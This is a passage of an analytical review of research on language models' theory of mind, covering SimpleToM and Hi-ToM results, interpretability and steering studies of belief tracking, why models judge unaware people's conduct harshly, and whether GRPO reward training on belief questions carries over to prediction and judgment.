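DynToM's questions about change are also not about behaviour. The experiment shows that being given the correct mental states isn't enough for a task that needs several further steps. It doesn't show whether a small model can take the single step from Mary's ignorance to her paying. DialToM, which also supplies the mental states, comes closer to testing this, but its wrong options may have misled the models that did badly.

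### Why recovery does not prove prior knowledge

Saxena and colleagues warn against concluding that a model already knew how to answer correctly just because a little help makes it do so. The improvement proves that ordinary testing underestimates what the model can achieve with help, but the help may have supplied some of what the answer required.

The support question comes from the same kind of situation as the test question, so a model that has just learned that one shopper pays for bad milk needs very little insight to answer that another pays for mouldy crisps. The stories don't have to be similar, though, since GPT-oss-20B predicted behaviour equally well, at 73.4%, when the answered example came from a different kind of situation. But the correct action in SimpleToM is always the one that a person unaware of the problem would take, so the example may have taught the model only to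 choose the more ordinary of two actions.

Three small adjustments to an adapter are unlikely to teach a model a new way of reasoning about minds, but they could easily strengthen a tendency it already has. That tendency might be to take into account what people know, or to choose the uneventful option. A tester could find out which by training the model on the shopper with the bad milk and then asking what Mary will do if she has seen the mould. A model that takes into account what people know would predict that she reports it, while one that had learned to choose the uneventful option would predict that she pays.

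The awareness sentence has a milder form of the same weakness. It doesn't include an answer, but a phrase such as "not aware" may suggest that someone in the story is unaware of something.

A model's failure to improve with training also doesn't prove that it lacks the capacity to do better. On Hi-ToM, a test of nested beliefs (what Alice thinks that Bob thinks), test-time training on answered questions left Qwen's score at 40.7%, but putting the same questions and answers in the prompt raised it to 60.6%.

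### Does GPT-4o have one model of how beliefs lead to actions?

Another approach is to test for the link directly. People seem to rely on a causal model in which beliefs and desires together produce actions. They apply the same model in new situations, and use it both to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o does the same, using the same May 2024 version of the model as Gu and colleagues.

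In Muchovej and colleagues' first setting, a character named Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both, and Jason can't see inside. The prompt states what is in the containers, what Jason believes is in them, and which fruit he likes. GPT-4o then has to predict which container he will open. The researchers tested all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and preferences, and compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of simple rule-based models. One of these models combined beliefs, desires and the effort of walking, as people do, while the others left out one or more of these factors.

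GPT-4o's answers best matched those of the complete, human-like model. Since the prompt states the belief, this is evidence that GPT-4o can predict an action from a belief when it doesn't have to infer the belief first. However, the setting is easy because Jason should open the nearby box in 85% of cases. Walking to the basket makes sense only if he thinks it contains something he likes and the box doesn't. A model that always predicted the box would be right most of the time, but it matched GPT-4o's answers less closely than the human-like model did.

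The second setting replaces the fruit with films. At a festival, one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Every case matches one from the first setting, with a wait instead of a walk. GPT-4o's predictions again matched the human-like model best, but less closely than before, and the second-best match was now a model that ignores beliefs. GPT-4o's predictions for the fruit and for the films correlated only moderately (0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

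The two settings differ, although Muchovej and colleagues call them logically equivalent. Someone who dislikes oranges can open a box of apples and oranges and take an apple, but someone who dislikes action films can't watch only the romance in an action-romance, and may sensibly prefer to wait for a pure romance. This difference affects two of the 27 combinations of belief and desire. If a perfectly consistent predictor predicted waiting in those two film cases and otherwise matched the human-like model, its predictions for the two settings would correlate at about 0.78. The difference could therefore explain part of the shortfall, but GPT-4o's correlation of 0.48 is well below 0.78.

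Muchovej and colleagues also ran the task backwards by telling GPT-4o what the character did and asking what he believed or liked. These answers should fit its own predictions. By Bayes's rule, if beliefs are independent of desires:

P(belief | action, desire) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief)

GPT-4o's answers did not fit well. They also fell short on a more lenient check, which tested only whether, by GPT-4o's own predictions, the mental state it inferred would lead to the action it was meant to explain. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions are unrelated to its inferences about mental states. That goes further than their results, because the two could be related without agreeing almost perfectly. But GPT-4o still failed a check that required its answers only to be consistent with each other, not to match how people reason.

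These findings suggest an answer between the two hypotheses. GPT-4o can connect beliefs to actions, but apparently not by applying one general rule everywhere. It may instead rely on many narrow patterns that work better for boxes of fruit than for films. That would also help explain why its behaviour scores on SimpleToM vary so much between situations. Muchovej and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, so the results may not hold for its successors.

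### What happens inside a model when it tracks a belief

If a model represents what a character believes, does it use that representation to predict what the character will do? *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how such a representation works. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds.

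Prakash and colleagues propose that the model labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. At each drink's position in the text, the model stores the labels of the character and container that go with that drink. When a question names a character and a container, the model uses their labels to find the right drink's label, then uses that label to retrieve the word for the drink. The researchers call these steps lookbacks because the model goes back to information it stored earlier. If the story says that one character can observe the other, another lookback adds what the observer has seen.

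To test this, they copied activations from one run of Llama-3-70B into another. In the first story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the right answer is coffee. The second story reverses the order of the characters and uses other drinks, so the right answer is tea, the first drink. When they copied the activations at the last position from the second story into the first, using layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is neither story's right answer. The copied activations must have stood for something like "the first drink", which is beer in the first story. When they used layers from about 56 on, the model answered "tea", so by then it had already retrieved the word.

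These experiments tested direct questions about beliefs, in 80 stories that the model answered correctly. They suggest how a model could fail to use an ability it has. If models work out a character's belief only when a question calls for it, "What does Bob believe?" would trigger the search, but "What will Bob do next?" might not. A reminder or an awareness sentence would help by triggering it. This is speculation, because the experiments include no action questions. Researchers could test it by copying the same activations while a model answers a question about behaviour and checking whether the predicted action changes.

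Zhu and colleagues did intervene on action questions, though with an older and much smaller model, Mistral-7B. They used stories from BigToM, including one in which a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while Noor either watches or doesn't. They added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's activations whether the statement was true and whether Noor would think so. Each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, had its own probes. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict Noor's view, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy.

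They then pushed the activations in the direction the probes associated with "true for Noor, false in fact". The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Both" means that the model answered correctly in both the true-belief and false-belief versions of the same scenario.

| Mistral-7B | Belief, true | Belief, false | Belief, both | Action, true | Action, false | Action, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
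| Unchanged | 95 | 33 | 31 | 92 | 30 | 26 |
| Pushed in a random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 | 92 | 29 | 25 |
| Pushed towards Noor's view | 85 | 66 | 58 | 88 | 41 | 31 |

The push doubled the accuracy of statements about false beliefs. It also improved predictions of action, while a random push did not, so the representation seems to have some influence on those predictions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes such effects on other tasks as a sign that the represented beliefs are causally important. The effect on action questions is modest. Accuracy rose by 11 points on false beliefs but fell by 4 on true ones, and the share of scenarios in which the model got both versions right increased by only 5 points. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' "think" vector involved a similar trade-off.

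Before the push, Mistral had almost no gap between its scores on belief and action questions, because it was bad at both false beliefs and the actions that follow from them. After the push improved its answers about beliefs, it got 66% of the false beliefs right but only 41% of the actions, a gap of 25 points. Larger models of the time had a gap without any push. On the same false-belief stories, GPT-4 got 98% of the belief questions and 81% of the action questions right, and GPT-3.5 got 69% and 19%.

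If Mistral had derived its predictions from its representation of Noor's belief, they should have improved about as much as its statements did. Its predictions may depend mainly on other things, such as the facts of the story. Or the direction may not suit action questions, since Zhu and colleagues found it using statements about beliefs. Later steering studies don't settle which explanation is right. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (2025), Chulo and Joshi raised the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on BigToM's belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. *CoSToM* (2026) locates the layers that matter most for theory of mind and adjusts their activations to match the correct mental states. Both methods target the belief itself, and Mistral's results suggest that improving it does not automatically improve predictions.

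## Why do models judge conduct worse than they predict it?

Most models seem to judge an act against the facts of the story, even when they can state that the character didn't know those facts. Reminding a large model that the character didn't know them corrects most of its predictions but often leaves its judgment unchanged. Judgments improve most when the model both considers what the character is aware of and writes out its reasoning.

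### Two readings of "reasonable"

Judging whether Mary acted reasonably requires a standard of reasonableness, while predicting her next step does not. "Reasonable" can mean sensible given what the person knew, or good given the facts. Paying for the tube of crisps was sensible because Mary had no sign that anything was wrong, but it was not a good purchase because the crisps were mouldy. SimpleToM's answer key uses the first meaning.

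Even on that reading, ignorance does not always excuse a person. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) explains that criminal law distinguishes people who act purposely or knowingly from those who are reckless or negligent. The law also treats people who deliberately avoid finding out more severely than those who are innocently unaware. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which applies these categories to companies, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a known risk and negligence as failing to take due care. Variations on Mary's story show the differences, although buying crisps is not a crime.

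| What Mary does | Her state of mind |
|---|---|
| She buys a sealed tube that looks fine | Innocent ignorance |
| She doesn't look at the tube, which has a torn seal | Negligence |
| She has heard that this batch is going mouldy, and buys it anyway | Recklessness |
| She avoids reading the recall notice so that she can say she didn't know | Wilful blindness |

A negligent person may be just as unaware as an innocent one, but the negligent person should have known. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), negligence in UK law depends on what an ordinary person would have foreseen. An ordinary shopper would not foresee mould in a sealed tube, so Mary's ignorance excuses her.

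SimpleToM's annotators removed stories in which the character was likely to notice the problem, which excludes the clearest cases of negligence, though some debatable ones may remain. For example, someone who buys a second-hand fridge without hearing it run doesn't know it is noisy, but a strict judge could call the purchase careless. Such cases might explain a few disagreements with the answer key, but they can hardly explain why Llama-3.1-405B condemned the character in nine out of ten stories.

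### What a reminder does to verdicts

Gu and colleagues gave eight models the mental-state reminder before the judgment question as well as before the behaviour question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Behaviour with reminder | Judgment | Judgment with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12.2 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.8 | 54.6 | 27.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 61.1 | 16.7 | 30.7 |
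| Llama-3.1-405B | 89.5 | 10.0 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o | 82.8 | 15.3 | 42.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.5 | 9.6 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4 | 90.1 | 19.5 | 54.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.9 | 24.9 | 84.1 |

The reminder raises most of the judgment scores, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores well above chance. With the reminder, Claude 3 Opus predicts the right action in 93.5% of stories but gives the right verdict in 41.3%. So in at least 52% of stories, it correctly predicts what the character will do but calls that same act unreasonable. The corresponding minimum for Llama-3.1-405B is about 64%.

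The two models with the lowest behaviour scores need a different explanation for their judgment scores. GPT-3.5's score rises to 53.0%, but most of its reminders were wrong. If it had followed them consistently, it would have scored 36.5%, the same as on attribution. It probably went from making a consistent error to something closer to guessing.

Llama-3.1-8B got worse instead, falling from near chance to 27.2%, even though its reminders were mostly correct. The reminder quotes the question of whether Mary is aware that the crisps are mouldy, so the model reads about the mould twice. If it judges her by the facts rather than by what she knows, this repetition may make it condemn her more readily. Gu and colleagues don't test this, but it could be tested with a reminder that leaves out the mould.

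### Awareness and reasoning work best together

Gu and colleagues also tried the other kinds of help on judgment questions, using three of the larger models.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 15.3 | 10.0 | 24.9 |
| System prompt about mental states | 14.9 | 9.9 | 27.1 |
| System prompt that also mentions awareness | 20.5 | 15.4 | 52.2 |
| Step by step | 39.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
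| Reminder | 42.2 | 25.8 | 84.1 |
| Step by step, with the awareness sentence | 86.7 | 79.9 | 77.8 |
| Reminder and awareness sentence, step by step | 94.7 | 90.7 | 96.5 |

For GPT-4o, mentioning awareness in the system prompt adds about 5 points, and reasoning step by step adds 24. Doing both adds 71 points, more than the 29-point sum of the separate gains. Llama shows nearly the same pattern, with gains of 5 and 25 points separately and 70 together. Claude gains 53 points from the combination, also more than the sum of its separate gains, 42.

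For predictions, a mention of awareness alone raises GPT-4o's behaviour score by 19 points, reasoning alone raises it by 13, and the two together raise it by 38, only slightly more than the sum. So a mention of awareness is often enough to correct a prediction, but a verdict usually needs the reasoning too. The comparison is a little rough because the awareness sentence appears in the system prompt in one condition and after the question in the other.

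With both kinds of help, GPT-4o judges almost as well as it predicts (86.7% against 87.4%). Llama still judges about 8 points worse than it predicts, and Claude 15 points worse. These models can evidently apply the right standard in most stories, but their ordinary answers follow a different one.

### An answered example can make verdicts worse

Saxena and colleagues found that helping a model predict behaviour can even make it worse at judging behaviour. In their main experiments, the answered example was always a behaviour question, even when the test question was about judgment. A model might read that a shopper pays for bad milk, then have to judge whether Mary was reasonable to pay for her crisps. The table shows the judgment scores.

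| Condition | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 74.0 | 26.2 | 3.1 |
| Test-time training | 74.5 | 26.4 | 5.3 |
| Answered behaviour example in the prompt | 45.4 | 14.0 | 26.8 |
| Reminder | 85.4 | 34.0 | 17.6 |
| Reminder and test-time training | 86.4 | 33.7 | 18.7 |

The example raised Llama's behaviour score from 28.9% to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%. It therefore made Llama more likely to predict correctly what an unaware person would do but misjudge whether they should do it. This happened in at least 52% of stories with the example. Without it, the share was at most 28.9%, because Llama predicted behaviour correctly in only that many stories.

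Qwen's judgment score fell even further, by almost 29 points, while its prediction score rose by 10. GPT-oss-20B improved on both, but its judgment score remained well below chance. Test-time training on the same example barely changed any model's judgments, though it raised Llama's behaviour score by 8 points.

It is unclear why the example hurts performance. A second story about something bad might make a model more disapproving. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that irrelevant negative material made models disapprove more of other people's behaviour. But that would not explain why GPT-oss-20B improved. The constant answer key could explain the improvement, if the example taught the model to expect that the unaware action is the approved one.

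### Why a longer chain is not enough

Gu and colleagues attribute the low judgment scores to the extra inference these questions require. A longer chain of inference gives a model more chances to make errors, and o1-preview does write somewhat more for judgment questions, averaging 605 output tokens against 536 for behaviour and 486 for attribution. However, such errors should pull scores towards 50%, not far below it.

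Suppose that a model first predicts what the character will do and then decides whether the act was reasonable. Let *a* be the accuracy of the prediction and *s* the probability that the last step draws the right conclusion from it. With two options, two errors cancel out, so if the errors are independent:

judgment accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s)

The expected judgment accuracy can never be further from 50% than the prediction accuracy, *a*. Llama-3.1-405B predicts behaviour with 58.2% accuracy, so its judgment accuracy should be between 41.8% and 58.2%, however bad the last step is, but it is actually 10.0%. GPT-4o's predictions are at chance, so its judgments should be too, but only 15.3% of them are right.

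The formula can fit these scores if the model goes straight from the belief to the verdict. If *a* is Llama's attribution accuracy of 97.8%, the last step would be right only about 8% of the time. An accuracy that low would mean the model consistently applies a wrong standard, rather than failing to follow a chain that is too long.

GPT-5's result is less clear-cut. Its behaviour score of 64.4% allows a judgment score anywhere from 35.6% to 64.4%, and it scored 40.0%. But to get that score, the last step would have to be right only about 15% of the time, which is much worse than guessing. The length of the chain could still explain why models need to write out their reasoning to replace a quick answer based on the facts with one based on what the character knew.

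### How much the ambiguity of the word explains

If models take "reasonable" to mean good given the facts, which is an unusual but possible reading, their answers are weak evidence about their theory of mind. The awareness sentence would then help by showing which reading the tester intends.

One of Gu and colleagues' rewordings counts against this explanation. They replaced "not reasonable" with a short criticism such as "irresponsible", which they got by asking a model to describe the character's conduct as if the character had known the key information. In the story, the character doesn't know it. Mould that nobody could have seen can make a purchase bad, but it doesn't make the buyer irresponsible. GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still chose the criticism in at least 70% of stories.

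Models can also apply an everyday standard of reasonableness when judging carelessness. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) repeated Chris Jaeger's study of how ordinary people judge negligence, with language models as the participants. The models read four accident scenarios and rated how negligent the person was, in about 5,500 valid trials. Like Jaeger's participants, they gave more weight to whether the person had followed common practice than to how much a precaution would have cost. Mary is clearly not negligent by that standard, since almost every shopper pays for a sealed tube without opening it.

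Gu and colleagues print no version of the question about whether the act was reasonable *given what the character knew*. That wording would remove the ambiguity, but it would also remind the model to consider the character's knowledge. A tester could avoid the reminder by asking instead whether the act turned out well, which the facts of the story settle. A model that could answer both questions about the same story would understand the two standards, and its answer to the original question would show which one it uses by default.

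### Claude's verdict on the volleyball invitation

A model can consider what people are aware of and still leave it out of its verdict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this with William, the man with the spider bite whose coworker invites him to play volleyball, when prompted to reason step by step about what each person was aware of.

Claude wrote that the story does not state whether the coworker knows about the bite. That is true, but readers of SimpleToM stories are meant to infer the answer, here from the bite being on William's stomach. Claude then wrote that a coworker who knew should suggest medical attention, and that one who didn't should at least allow that William might not want to play. It concluded that expecting enthusiasm was unreasonable "regardless of awareness of the specific issue".

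Claude recognised that the standard depends on what the coworker knows, but it avoided settling what he knew by finding a fault that would apply either way. It also listed not suggesting a doctor among the coworker's actions, which it could only have taken from the phrase "and not" in the question. It later treated this omission as a sign of either ignorance or a lack of concern. The question's wording clearly affected the reasoning here, but we can't tell from one trace how often this happens.

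Without a reminder, Claude had declined to infer that the coworker was unaware. When the prompt also included its own answer saying so, Claude wrote that the coworker had no reason to suspect a problem and that nobody could expect advice about a condition the coworker did not know existed.

### Hindsight, outcomes and hidden facts

People also find it hard to judge a decision without using what they know about how it ended. In a study of outcome bias, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) described medical decisions to people, who rated the same decision as worse when it ended badly. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes hindsight bias, a related but distinct effect in which people who learn an outcome overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand.

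Outcome bias in the strict sense cannot explain the verdict on Mary, because the story has no outcome. Nobody has eaten the crisps, and the hidden mould was already there when she picked up the tube. Hindsight bias fits better. A model that has read about the mould might overestimate how easily Mary could have suspected it, and could then say without contradiction that she did not know about it but should have.

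Some evidence suggests that models have hindsight bias. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites work by Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who compared clinical timelines and found that models' judgments shifted when the timeline included the outcome. The paper itself separates a forecast made without the outcome from an attempt to reconstruct that forecast afterwards. A tester could apply the same method to Mary's case by asking a model how likely a sealed tube is to contain mouldy crisps, once before it has read about the mould and once after, with an instruction to answer from Mary's position. If the second estimate were much higher, hindsight would be a plausible cause of the harsh verdicts.

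A simpler explanation is that models disapprove of whoever is nearest to something bad in the text. SimpleToM could be used to test this, because the language models that generated its stories varied how bad the hidden fact was. Gu and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the stories from 1 to 5 for harm and for unethical content, and published the ratings. If this explanation is right, models should condemn Mary more often when the hidden fact is fried rats than when it is mould, although she knows about neither.

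Other studies make such an effect plausible. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers steered models towards anger before asking them to assign blame for accidents such as medical errors and workplace safety lapses. Anger tended to increase blame when the models reasoned before answering. When they didn't, the effect could disappear or reverse in some models. So reasoning does not always prevent irrelevant influences from affecting a verdict.

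Models can also miss a detail that should change a moral judgment. In an example from *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people approved of someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, rating the behavior 2.56 on average. The average fell to −0.32 when the person paid off debts before buying food for their children. GPT-4o-mini rated the two almost identically, at 3.70 and 3.81. The model was too lenient here rather than too harsh, but both kinds of error seem to come from judging the general topic instead of the detail that matters. However, this is a single item, and the detail is not about anyone's beliefs.

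### Is it caution from safety training?

Developers train models to warn about danger, so a model might call any act unreasonable if it involves spoiled food or a venomous snake. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training is one reason models *predict* well in the healthcare stories. Safety training could also explain why the same models judge those stories badly, if they learned to discourage people from buying dubious medicines and treated the question about reasonableness as a request for advice.

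Models can be more lenient than people, so general harshness is not the explanation. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) measured how responsible models hold patients for illnesses linked to alcohol, smoking, drugs or bad diet. Reasoning models answered much as people do, while non-reasoning models held patients less responsible than people do, and the difference grew when the question used the word "fault". But these patients know about their habits, so the study doesn't show how models judge someone who is unaware of a danger.

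Models seem to hold some verdicts of no fault less firmly than verdicts of blame. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) altered first-person accounts of conflicts and recorded how often a model changed its verdict. Verdicts that no one was at fault changed in 54.0% of cases, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other person. The right answer about Mary is also that she did nothing wrong, so a small change may be enough to overturn it. However, verdicts that blamed everyone were nearly as unstable (50.6%), and changes to the content of an account did not consistently shift blame in one direction. So the instability may come more from close cases than from a readiness to blame.

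A direct test of the caution explanation would compare a model's answers to the same judgment questions before and after safety training. Without that test, caution remains possible, but it has less support than the broader explanation that models judge by the facts. Legal tests of models have not helped much because, according to *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), a study of simulated jurors, earlier benchmarks for predicting common-law verdicts did not consider the defendant's state of mind.

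### How people judge accidental harm

How much people blame an agent depends on what the agent knows, what the agent wants and what the act leads to, according to *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021). To separate the effects of belief and outcome, Liane Young and colleagues (2007) varied both in the same stories. In one, Grace puts a white powder in a friend's coffee.

| | The powder is sugar | The powder is poison |
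|---|---|---|
| Grace thinks it is sugar | Harmless act | Accidental harm |
| Grace thinks it is poison | Attempted harm | Intentional harm |

Someone who judged only by the facts would condemn Grace in both cases on the right, while someone who judged only by her belief would condemn her in both cases in the bottom row. Young and colleagues' participants relied mainly on her belief, and judged an attempt to poison the friend more severely than an accidental poisoning. In brain scans taken as they judged, the right temporoparietal junction, a region involved in thinking about other people's minds, responded most strongly to the attempted harm.

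Children gradually learn to excuse accidents. In *The accidental transgressor* (2011), Melanie Killen and colleagues told 162 children aged about three to seven a story in which a child helping to tidy up throws away a paper bag, not knowing it holds a classmate's cupcake. Children who failed a standard false-belief test were more likely to think the child in the story had meant harm. In a second experiment, with 46 children, those who failed the test were also more willing to accept punishing the child for the accident.

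The explanation for the children's judgments doesn't transfer easily to the models' judgments about Mary and her tube of crisps, although the comparison is an obvious one. The children who blamed the child for the accident had trouble with false beliefs in general, whereas models usually answer correctly that Mary is unaware. The models' problem would resemble the children's only if those correct answers came from a habit of answering "not aware", which SimpleToM cannot rule out.

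Joseph Moran and colleagues (2011) found a closer parallel in autistic adults who did as well as a comparison group on a false-belief task. They asked both groups to judge acts that varied in intention and outcome in the same way as Grace's. The groups' judgments differed only on accidental harm. Non-autistic participants judged accidents less severely than failed attempts to cause harm, while autistic participants did not reliably distinguish between the two. Moran and colleagues concluded that the autistic participants gave less weight to the innocent intention and, as a result, more to the bad outcome.

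So a person can pass a belief test and still give the belief little weight in a moral judgment. This makes the models' pattern less strange and supports testing judgment separately, but models and autistic adults need not share a cause. The autistic participants gave somewhat less weight to an innocent intention in stories where someone came to harm. The large 2024 models called an act unreasonable in most stories, even though usually, as in Mary's case, nothing had happened yet.

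The human studies also suggest testing models on attempted harm, which SimpleToM doesn't include. All of its stories belong in the same box of the table as accidental harm, because the person's belief is innocent but the facts are bad. If Grace tries to poison her friend with what turns out to be sugar, a model that judges by the facts should excuse her, while a model that is merely cautious should condemn her because the story mentions poison.

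## Do rewards on belief questions carry over to prediction and judgment?

Rewarding a model for correct answers to belief questions makes it much better at similar belief questions. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether this training also makes the model better at predicting and judging what people do. The indirect evidence is mostly discouraging, because the improvement often disappears when the stories or the answer format change, even if the new questions are still about beliefs.

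### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers questions and a simple program compares each answer with a known correct one. The method suits belief questions because most have one short answer, such as "in the red envelope". The model must produce correct answers itself, without worked solutions to copy, and training then makes such answers more likely.

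Most of the studies below use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to train a model for mathematics. For a single question, it works as follows:

1. Sample a group of answers. The model answers the same question several times, usually 8 or 16. It picks each token partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
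3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score.
4. Divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which measures how spread out they are. The result is called the answer's advantage.
5. Update the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

As a formula:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

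Suppose a model is asked eight times where Sally thinks the marble is and answers correctly six times. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Every token in an answer, including the chain of thought, gets the same advantage. If the model reasons badly but still names the right place, the update reinforces the bad reasoning too.

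Researchers usually add a small reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in a required format. They also limit how far one update can change the probability of an answer. The exact scores matter little, because scoring answers 2 and −2 instead of 1 and 0 gives the same advantages after steps 3 and 4.

### Why better belief answers may not improve predictions

Two models may both say that Mary is unaware of the mould, even though one would predict that she pays for the crisps and the other that she reports them. Both score 1 on the belief question, so the reward does not directly train the second model to change its prediction. Its predictions can improve only as a side effect, if training changes parameters that the model also uses to predict behaviour.

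For one small update, we can write this side effect approximately as:

change in log p(right prediction) ≈ step size × (b · a)

Here *b* is the direction of parameter change that increases reward on belief questions, and *a* is the direction that makes the right prediction more probable. The product b · a is positive if the two directions partly agree, zero if they are unrelated, and negative if they conflict. Rewarding the model on belief questions does nothing to make this product positive.

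There is some reason to expect rewards on belief questions to carry over to prediction and judgment. When Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral-7B's activations towards a character's false belief, the model's predictions of action improved, although only a third as much as its statements about beliefs. Reward training could also teach a model to write out who has seen what. If the model did the same before predicting behaviour, its predictions might improve a great deal, since Gu and colleagues' awareness sentence had that effect on large models.

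But a belief question already raises the topic of belief. A model can learn to answer "Is Mary aware of the mould?" perfectly without learning to consider her awareness when asked only what she will do next. The large models in Gu and colleagues' study seem to fail to consider awareness in such cases.

Rewards on belief questions seem even less likely to carry over to judgment than to prediction. The model's judgment of Mary also depends on whether it goes by what she knew or by the facts, and these rewards don't favor either standard.

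### Questions that a model already answers correctly

If all the answers in a group are right, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so programs add a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero.) Such a group has no effect on the model's answers. The same is true if all the answers are wrong. With groups of eight and a probability *p* of answering correctly, this happens with probability:

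p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

The table shows how fast the useful groups disappear as accuracy rises.

| Accuracy | Groups of 8 with identical scores | Groups of 16 with identical scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | less than 0.1% |
| 75% | 10% | 1% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 98% | 85% | 72% |
| 99.4% | 95% | 91% |

Several of the strongest models on SimpleToM answer about 98% of attribution questions correctly, so at least 85% of their groups would be useless for training. The true share would be higher because this calculation assumes that all questions are equally difficult. If a model always got the same 2% of questions wrong and the rest right, no group would contain both right and wrong answers, so the model would have nothing to learn from.

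Dividing by the standard deviation partly compensates. In a group with seven right answers and one wrong one, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65, so the update discourages it strongly. But a model that already scores 98% on attribution can gain at most 2 points there, whereas GPT-5's gap on SimpleToM is 34 points for behaviour and 58 for judgment. To narrow those gaps, training would have to change how the model uses beliefs, as well as correct the few it gets wrong.

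*ZenGen* (2026) trains only on questions that the model sometimes but not always answers correctly. This makes training more efficient by skipping questions that are too easy or too hard, but it also leaves out most of the attribution questions that a strong model can already answer.

### Small models that answer fourth-order questions

Researchers who train models on beliefs usually choose harder questions than whether Mary is aware of the mould. Hi-ToM, for example, has questions such as "Where does Ann think that Ben thinks that Cat thinks that Dan thinks the beans are?" This is a fourth-order question, because it nests four people's beliefs. Each question has 15 options, so guessing gets about 7% right.

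Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, used GRPO to train five Qwen2.5 models with between half a billion and 7 billion parameters. One of the two 7B models accepts much longer texts. The training set had 2,000 questions in the style of Hi-ToM, up to the third order, and 1,200 from ExploreToM, another set of stories about who knows what. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2. Correct formatting added 1 point and incorrect formatting subtracted 1. GRPO compared answers in groups of 16.

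For comparison, the researchers trained the same models by supervised fine-tuning, which directly makes the correct answer more probable, without sampling or rewards. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the original Hi-ToM questions, which cover all orders, and on 600 fourth-order questions. The training set contained no fourth-order questions.

| Model | Hi-ToM, before | Hi-ToM, rewards | Hi-ToM, supervised | Fourth order, before | Fourth order, rewards | Fourth order, supervised |
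|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 30.3 | 70.8 | 81.0 | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| 1.5B | 40.7 | 79.2 | 80.5 | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 |
| 3B | 39.2 | 81.2 | 87.0 | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| 7B | 52.2 | 83.3 | 87.3 | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 |
| 7B, long texts | 40.7 | 84.5 | 86.5 | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 |

Rewards raised the Hi-ToM scores by 31 to 44 points, about 40 on average. Even the half-billion-parameter model answered most of the fourth-order questions correctly, far more than GPT-4o (46.2%). The models also improved on ToMi, a set of stories not in the training data. For example, the 3B model's score rose from 47.8% to 80.2%.

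Lu and colleagues doubt that the smaller models learned to reason about minds, even though these results look like strong evidence of generalisation. After training, the 1.5B model's responses were 88% shorter, and the two smallest models often just repeated the final answer. Supervised training, which never rewarded any reasoning, worked about as well as rewards and often better. Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve these tests without simulating anyone's mental states.

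The 7B models kept writing reasoning of about the same length. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the long-text model's reasoning without its last sentence, GPT-4o-mini did better on fourth-order questions than DeepSeek-V3 did alone (58.7%). The reasoning evidently contained useful information, though it may also have given away the answer before the last sentence.

The table gives another reason for doubt. Four of the five models trained with rewards did better on the fourth-order questions than on Hi-ToM as a whole, which includes much simpler ones. That would be odd if they were working through each person's view in turn, because a fourth-order question has more steps where they could make a mistake.

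### The same training, tested on different belief questions

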